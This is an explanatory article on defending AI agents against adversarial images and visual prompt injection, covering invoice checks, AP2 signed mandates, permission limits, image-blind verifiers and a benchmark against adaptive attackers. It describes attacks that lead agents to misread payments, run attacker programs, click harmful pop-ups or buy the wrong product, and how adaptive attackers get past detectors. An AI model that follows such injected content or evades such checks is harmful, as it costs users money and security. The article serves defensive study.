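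The number of invoices people have to check depends on how accurate the readers are on unaltered documents. If two readers each get 98% of totals right, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 40 of every 1,000 unaltered invoices. Many companies could manage to have a person check that many. With readers as inaccurate as Pix2Struct and Donut, people would have to check most invoices.

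Comparing the outputs of two readers protects less if the attacker has the parameters of both, because one image can work against several known models. An operator should therefore choose a second reader that works differently from the first, preferably one the attacker can't identify.

Wu and colleagues' caption check, described earlier, applied the same idea to product photos. It cut the attack's success rate almost to zero, but they expected an attacker who knew about the check to succeed in up to 38% of cases. By considering such an attacker, they judged their defence by the standard that Athalye and colleagues proposed.

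A browser already has the text of a web page's prices and button labels, so software can compare that text with what the model read from the screenshot. Perturbing the pixels doesn't change the text. But the check is only as trustworthy as the page's author. A shop's code can confirm the price beside a seller's photo, but an attacker who owns the page can falsify the source as well as the picture. A PDF has the same weakness, because its extractable text can differ from what it displays. A second reader used as a check should therefore work from the page as a person would see it.

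Page source can't confirm how many plants a photo shows if the only description is one the seller wrote. Comparing readings helps only if the attack causes a misreading. Aichberger and colleagues' wallpaper patch makes the model write the attacker's program directly, without first reporting anything false about the screen, so the model could read every label correctly in a separate check and still write that program at its next step.

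## Checks between perception and action

An operator can also assume that the model will sometimes misread an image, and can limit the consequences. Accounts departments have long done this because human clerks also misread invoices. The most useful checks compare the agent's proposed action with a record or limit that an attacker can't change by altering the image.

### An invoice for 1,250 euros

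Suppose a company orders five monitors at 230 euros each, plus 100 euros for delivery. A person who opens the supplier's invoice sees the correct total of 1,250 euros, but a perturbation makes the agent read 12,500.

The simplest check is a sum. Ordinary software adds up the line items that the agent extracted, gets 1,250 instead of 12,500, and holds the invoice. To get past this check, the attacker has to falsify other figures as well. If the agent reads 50 monitors and 1,000 euros for delivery, then

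$$50\times 230+1{,}000=12{,}500$$

and the sum is correct. That takes at least three false readings instead of one, and Pintore and colleagues found that forcing several answers at once was harder on Pix2Struct and almost impossible on Donut. The company shouldn't ask the model itself whether the items add up, because an attacker who controls its other answers may control that one too.

The software then compares the invoice with the purchase order. The company's own database lists five monitors, so an invoice for 50 doesn't match. This check is vulnerable because the agent also reads the order number from the page. If the same supplier has another open order for 12,500 euros, a false order number could lead the software to compare the invoice with the wrong order. Delivery records would reveal the error, unless the goods from the larger order had already arrived.

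The next check is a payment limit. If the agent may pay up to 5,000 euros on its own, a payment of 12,500 needs a person's approval. But an attacker who knows the limit could aim for 4,950, so the limit caps the loss without detecting the misreading. The company could overpay by up to 3,750 euros on this invoice, and by up to 37,500 on ten like it if there is no daily limit.

The last check requires a person to approve any payment to an account the company hasn't paid before. It doesn't help here, because the company has already paid this supplier and only the amount is wrong.

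Checks can miss an altered account number on the first invoice from a new supplier. If someone changes the file on its way to the company so that the agent reads the right total but the wrong bank account, the items still add up, the order matches and the amount is below the limit. The company has no earlier payment to compare with the account number. International account numbers contain check digits, but these only catch accidental errors, and the attacker will have chosen a real account.

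The rule for new payees stops this payment, but it also stops every other first payment to a supplier, so the protection depends on how the person reviews it. If they approve the payment from the agent's summary alone, the money goes to the attacker. If they compare the account number with the page, they will notice the difference, because the perturbation misleads the model but not the person. But if a fraudster has visibly printed the false number, the number on the page will match the agent's. The company then has to confirm the number with the supplier, using contact details that didn't come from the invoice.

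None of the invoice experiments described earlier forced a false account number. Forcing one would probably be harder than forcing a false total, because account numbers often have more than 20 characters and the model would have to output every one as the attacker intended.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for purchases made by AI agents. Google published the first version in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. It relies on mandates, signed digital records of what the user has authorised. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers the purchase and a payment mandate covers the payment. The merchant signs the final basket, and both mandates contain a hash of the basket, which is a short code computed from its contents. Changing an item or a price changes the hash, so nobody can use the approval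 for a different basket.

If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may operate. If the user is absent, they sign limits in advance, such as a budget. The agent later signs the basket with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies use ordinary code to check that the basket and payment stay within those limits.

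Valid signatures therefore establish that the user, or an agent the user authorised, approved this basket at this price, and that nobody changed it afterwards. In a dispute, they are evidence of what each party saw. They don't establish that the agent chose the right product. The specification doesn't define how the agent works out what the user wants.

Suppose a user asks for a white phone for up to 300 euros, and a perturbed photo makes the agent mistake a black phone for a white one. The merchant truthfully signs a basket with a black phone for 280 euros. Every signature is valid and the price is within the budget. A user who is present might notice the colour on the final screen, but an absent user is protected only if the signed limits include the colour in a form that software can check.

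Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, reach the same conclusion about manipulated context in general. They catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of the protocol and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own test system. Their demonstrations therefore show what is possible under the protocol, not how well a particular shop would withstand an attack. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had made a similar point about an earlier version, which checks the cryptography but can't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy.

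The limits also give no protection if developers leave them empty. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, examined two sample shopping agents that come with AP2. The agent that buys while the user is absent sets permitted payees and a price range. The agent for users who are present sets no limits, and the protocol's software reports no violation when the list of limits is empty. The main protection against a wrong choice is then the user's own check of the basket.

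AP2 would not yet help with many supplier invoices. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the initial version as supporting "pull" payments, such as credit and debit cards, where the payee collects the money. Support for real-time bank transfers is planned.

### Limiting what the agent can do

An agent with restricted permissions has only the access that its task requires. For example, an agent that processes invoices can prepare a payment but not release it. Isolated execution means running the agent in a separate environment, such as a virtual machine without passwords or private files. If Aichberger and colleagues' wallpaper patch made an agent there run a program that fills the computer's memory, the program would disrupt only the virtual machine.

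Restrictions on an agent's actions have to match the harm they are meant to prevent. The agent in the wallpaper experiments could run any Python code, but removing that permission would have left both attacks possible. Aichberger and colleagues wrote both target programs with the agent's ordinary functions for opening a program, typing text and pressing a key. A list of programs that the agent may open could have stopped the attack that needed a terminal. The other attack opened a browser, which most agents need, so an operator would have to limit the websites the agent can visit instead.

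Restricting a model's permissions doesn't stop it from attempting something harmful. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models only the permissions they needed for harmless tasks, then put visible forged alerts and instructions into the images they received. GPT-5 produced the output the attacker wanted in 44% of web tasks and 75% of desktop tasks. On documents such as receipts and CVs, the rates ranged from 21% for Gemini 3 Pro to 79% for SEED-1.8. However, the study scored only what the models wrote or where they proposed to click, and it did not repeat the test with wider permissions, so the results don't show how much harm the restrictions would have prevented.

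In their *AgentHijack* experiments, Liu and colleagues followed attacks from the model's text to the resulting changes on the machine. They suggest a defence for each layer of the agent but did not test any of these defences.

| Layer | Suggested defence |
|---|---|
| Web page | Label where content comes from, check its integrity and raise an alert if something unexpectedly replaces part of a controlled page |
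| Model output | Check that the output fits the task and look for dangerous commands, with more than a list of banned words |
| Action parser | Apply special checks to opening a terminal, copying files, changing settings and controlling services |
| Execution | Separate privileges more strictly, and require confirmation or a sandbox for terminal commands and system changes |
| Audit | Keep screenshots, parsed actions, logs and the results of checks on the machine |

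Checks between perception and action are hard to design. In one experiment, a parser that refused to open a terminal would have prevented all 122 successful attacks, but also all four harmless tasks. A usable check has to examine the command itself and distinguish writing a short note from copying a private key.

### A verifier that doesn't receive the image

Aichberger and colleagues propose a verifier that would receive only the user's request and the agent's next actions, so a perturbation in the screenshot couldn't affect it directly. If the user asked for a summary of recent posts and the agent proposed opening a terminal, the verifier could detect that the action is unrelated to the request. They did not build the verifier, so their work doesn't measure how many attacks it would stop or how often it would interrupt normal work.

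An action such as "click on element 14" is hard to check without seeing the screen, since element 14 could be a search button or a payment button. Software can add the button's label from the page's code, but on a hostile page the attacker also writes the label. A link's address is more reliable, because the browser will go there.

The verifier also must not receive the model's explanation of its action, because a patch that controls the model's output can supply a convincing explanation along with the command. If the verifier is a language model, even the text the agent is about to type could contain a message meant to influence it. The operator can reduce this risk by passing the action type, program and destination in fixed fields and letting ordinary code decide the clear cases.

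A third difficulty is that normal tasks involve steps the user never mentioned. A user who asks an agent to install tmux doesn't ask for a terminal, but the agent needs one. A verifier that is too strict blocks the installation, while one that is too lenient might accept the extra command that copied a file in Liu and colleagues' demonstration.

Aichberger and colleagues also propose consistency checks, in which the agent compares its next action with the request and the current state of the task. These checks need no second model, but the agent's model may still receive the hostile screenshot when it makes the comparison. The attacker could then try to control the result of the check as well as the action.

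### Plausible errors leave no trace

A verifier that cannot see the image would do little to catch a misread amount on the invoice. The user has asked the agent to pay this month's bills, and the agent proposes to pay 12,500 euros to a known supplier. Nothing in the request contradicts that amount. The verifier can object only if it also has the purchase order, and in that case ordinary code could compare the amounts instead.

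A check on actions works when an attack makes the agent do something it would otherwise rarely do. A shopping agent hardly ever needs to copy a login key, so an operator can forbid copying one with little effect on the agent's normal work. But the agent has to buy products, and an attack that makes it choose the wrong one results in a purchase that looks ordinary.

Louck and colleagues' experiments show the difference clearly, although they altered the text of product descriptions rather than the pixels of product photos. They tested three attacks on shopping agents that used AP2. The first instructed the agent to fetch another user's payment details. The second led the agent to assemble a basket that differed from the products on display. The third used only a false claim about a product's stock or its relation to other models, with no instruction, to make a more expensive product seem the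 better choice. On the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, the attacks succeeded in 90%, 56% and 73.3% of cases, respectively.

Louck and colleagues then built a defence called A-VIP, which ties each request for payment details to the user's shopping session and compares each line of the basket with the listing the merchant displayed. In their tests, these checks blocked the theft of payment details and the altered baskets without blocking any legitimate purchases.

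The signatures couldn't block the false claim, because the resulting basket matched the listing. A-VIP can only ask the user to confirm spending that they haven't authorised, and it doesn't need to ask if the user has stated a budget. Similarly, if a perturbed photo made an agent count five plants in a picture of one, neither the signatures nor the spending check would reveal the error if the planter cost less than the budget.

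A model may still resist the false claim. The claim worked to some extent on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, but it succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies. This resistance may not carry over to images, since a model that rejects a seller's text may still rely on its vision encoder's output.

### A benchmark with an attacker who adapts

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested existing defences against an attacker who knows how they work. They added pop-ups to copies of pages from ten websites. The pop-ups looked like routine notices, such as a request to sign in again, but their buttons led to a harmful download, a fake sign-in page or a page that asked for permissions. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the file, typed into the sign-in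 form or granted the permission before the defence raised an alarm.

One type of agent received only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The defences included detectors for hostile content, extra instructions in the agent's prompt, and a guard called DeAction that compares each proposed action with the user's task. The attacker could revise a pop-up in response to the defence, with at most ten attempts per page. The table shows attack success rates.

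| Defence | Screenshot only, fixed pop-ups | Screenshot only, adapted | With page elements, fixed pop-ups | With page elements, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction (action guard) | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Examples of cautious behaviour in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Average of all defences (10 and 11) | 78.2% | 91.9% | 81.4% | 92.0% |

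Most of the defences had hardly any effect even on the fixed pop-ups, so attackers could gain little by adapting the pop-ups to them. Adaptation mattered most against the defences that had seemed effective. SnapGuard's low attack success rates on the fixed pop-ups came mainly from a check of the page's visual complexity, which is a poor indicator of whether the page is hostile.

DeAction's results fit the argument about plausible errors. It flagged clicks on pop-ups that offered notifications or a browser extension, which had nothing to do with the user's task. A request to sign in before continuing, by contrast, looks like part of almost any task on a website. But these results don't show how well an image-blind verifier would work, because DeAction receives the screenshot and, in these tests, ran on the same small model as the agent.

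The benchmark excludes pixel-level perturbations, so its average of 92% doesn't estimate how often they would get past these defences. An attacker using such perturbations would normally need a model's parameters and, if a guard also receives the image, would have to mislead both the agent and the guard. But detectors might be easier to get past. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, WAInjectBench, in which detectors largely failed on perturbations that people can't see. Defences against pixel-level perturbations also need to be tested against an attacker who knows about them, as with the encoders and cleaning methods in the previous section.

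### The cost of asking the user

DeAction raised many false alarms. On harmless pages, it interrupted 43 of 60 runs of the agent that received page elements and 5 of 60 runs of the screenshot-only agent. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. It then stopped every attack with the fixed pop-ups, but it flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1% before retraining. The researchers did not report adapting the attack to the retrained detector.

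If every alarm leads to a question, these errors take up the user's time and attention. If an agent takes 40 steps to complete a task and the user needs five seconds to check each one, the user spends more than three minutes supervising, which for many tasks removes the reason to use an agent. The user is also likely to start approving steps without reading them, and the confirmations then provide little protection.

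It makes more sense to ask the user for confirmation only before actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse, such as paying a new account, sending private files or deleting data. The request should show more than the agent's own summary, because the summary repeats any misreading. A perturbed image still looks right to a person, which gives the user an advantage over the model. If the confirmation screen places the product photo next to the words "five plants", or the relevant part of the invoice next to the amount, the user can quickly spot the error.

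Developers don't claim that training alone will make these checks unnecessary. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible and tells implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, similarly says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that developers still have work to do on prompt injection. It points businesses that deploy agents to established controls that don't depend on a model's judgement, so those businesses have to set the payment limits, permissions and confirmation rules themselves.
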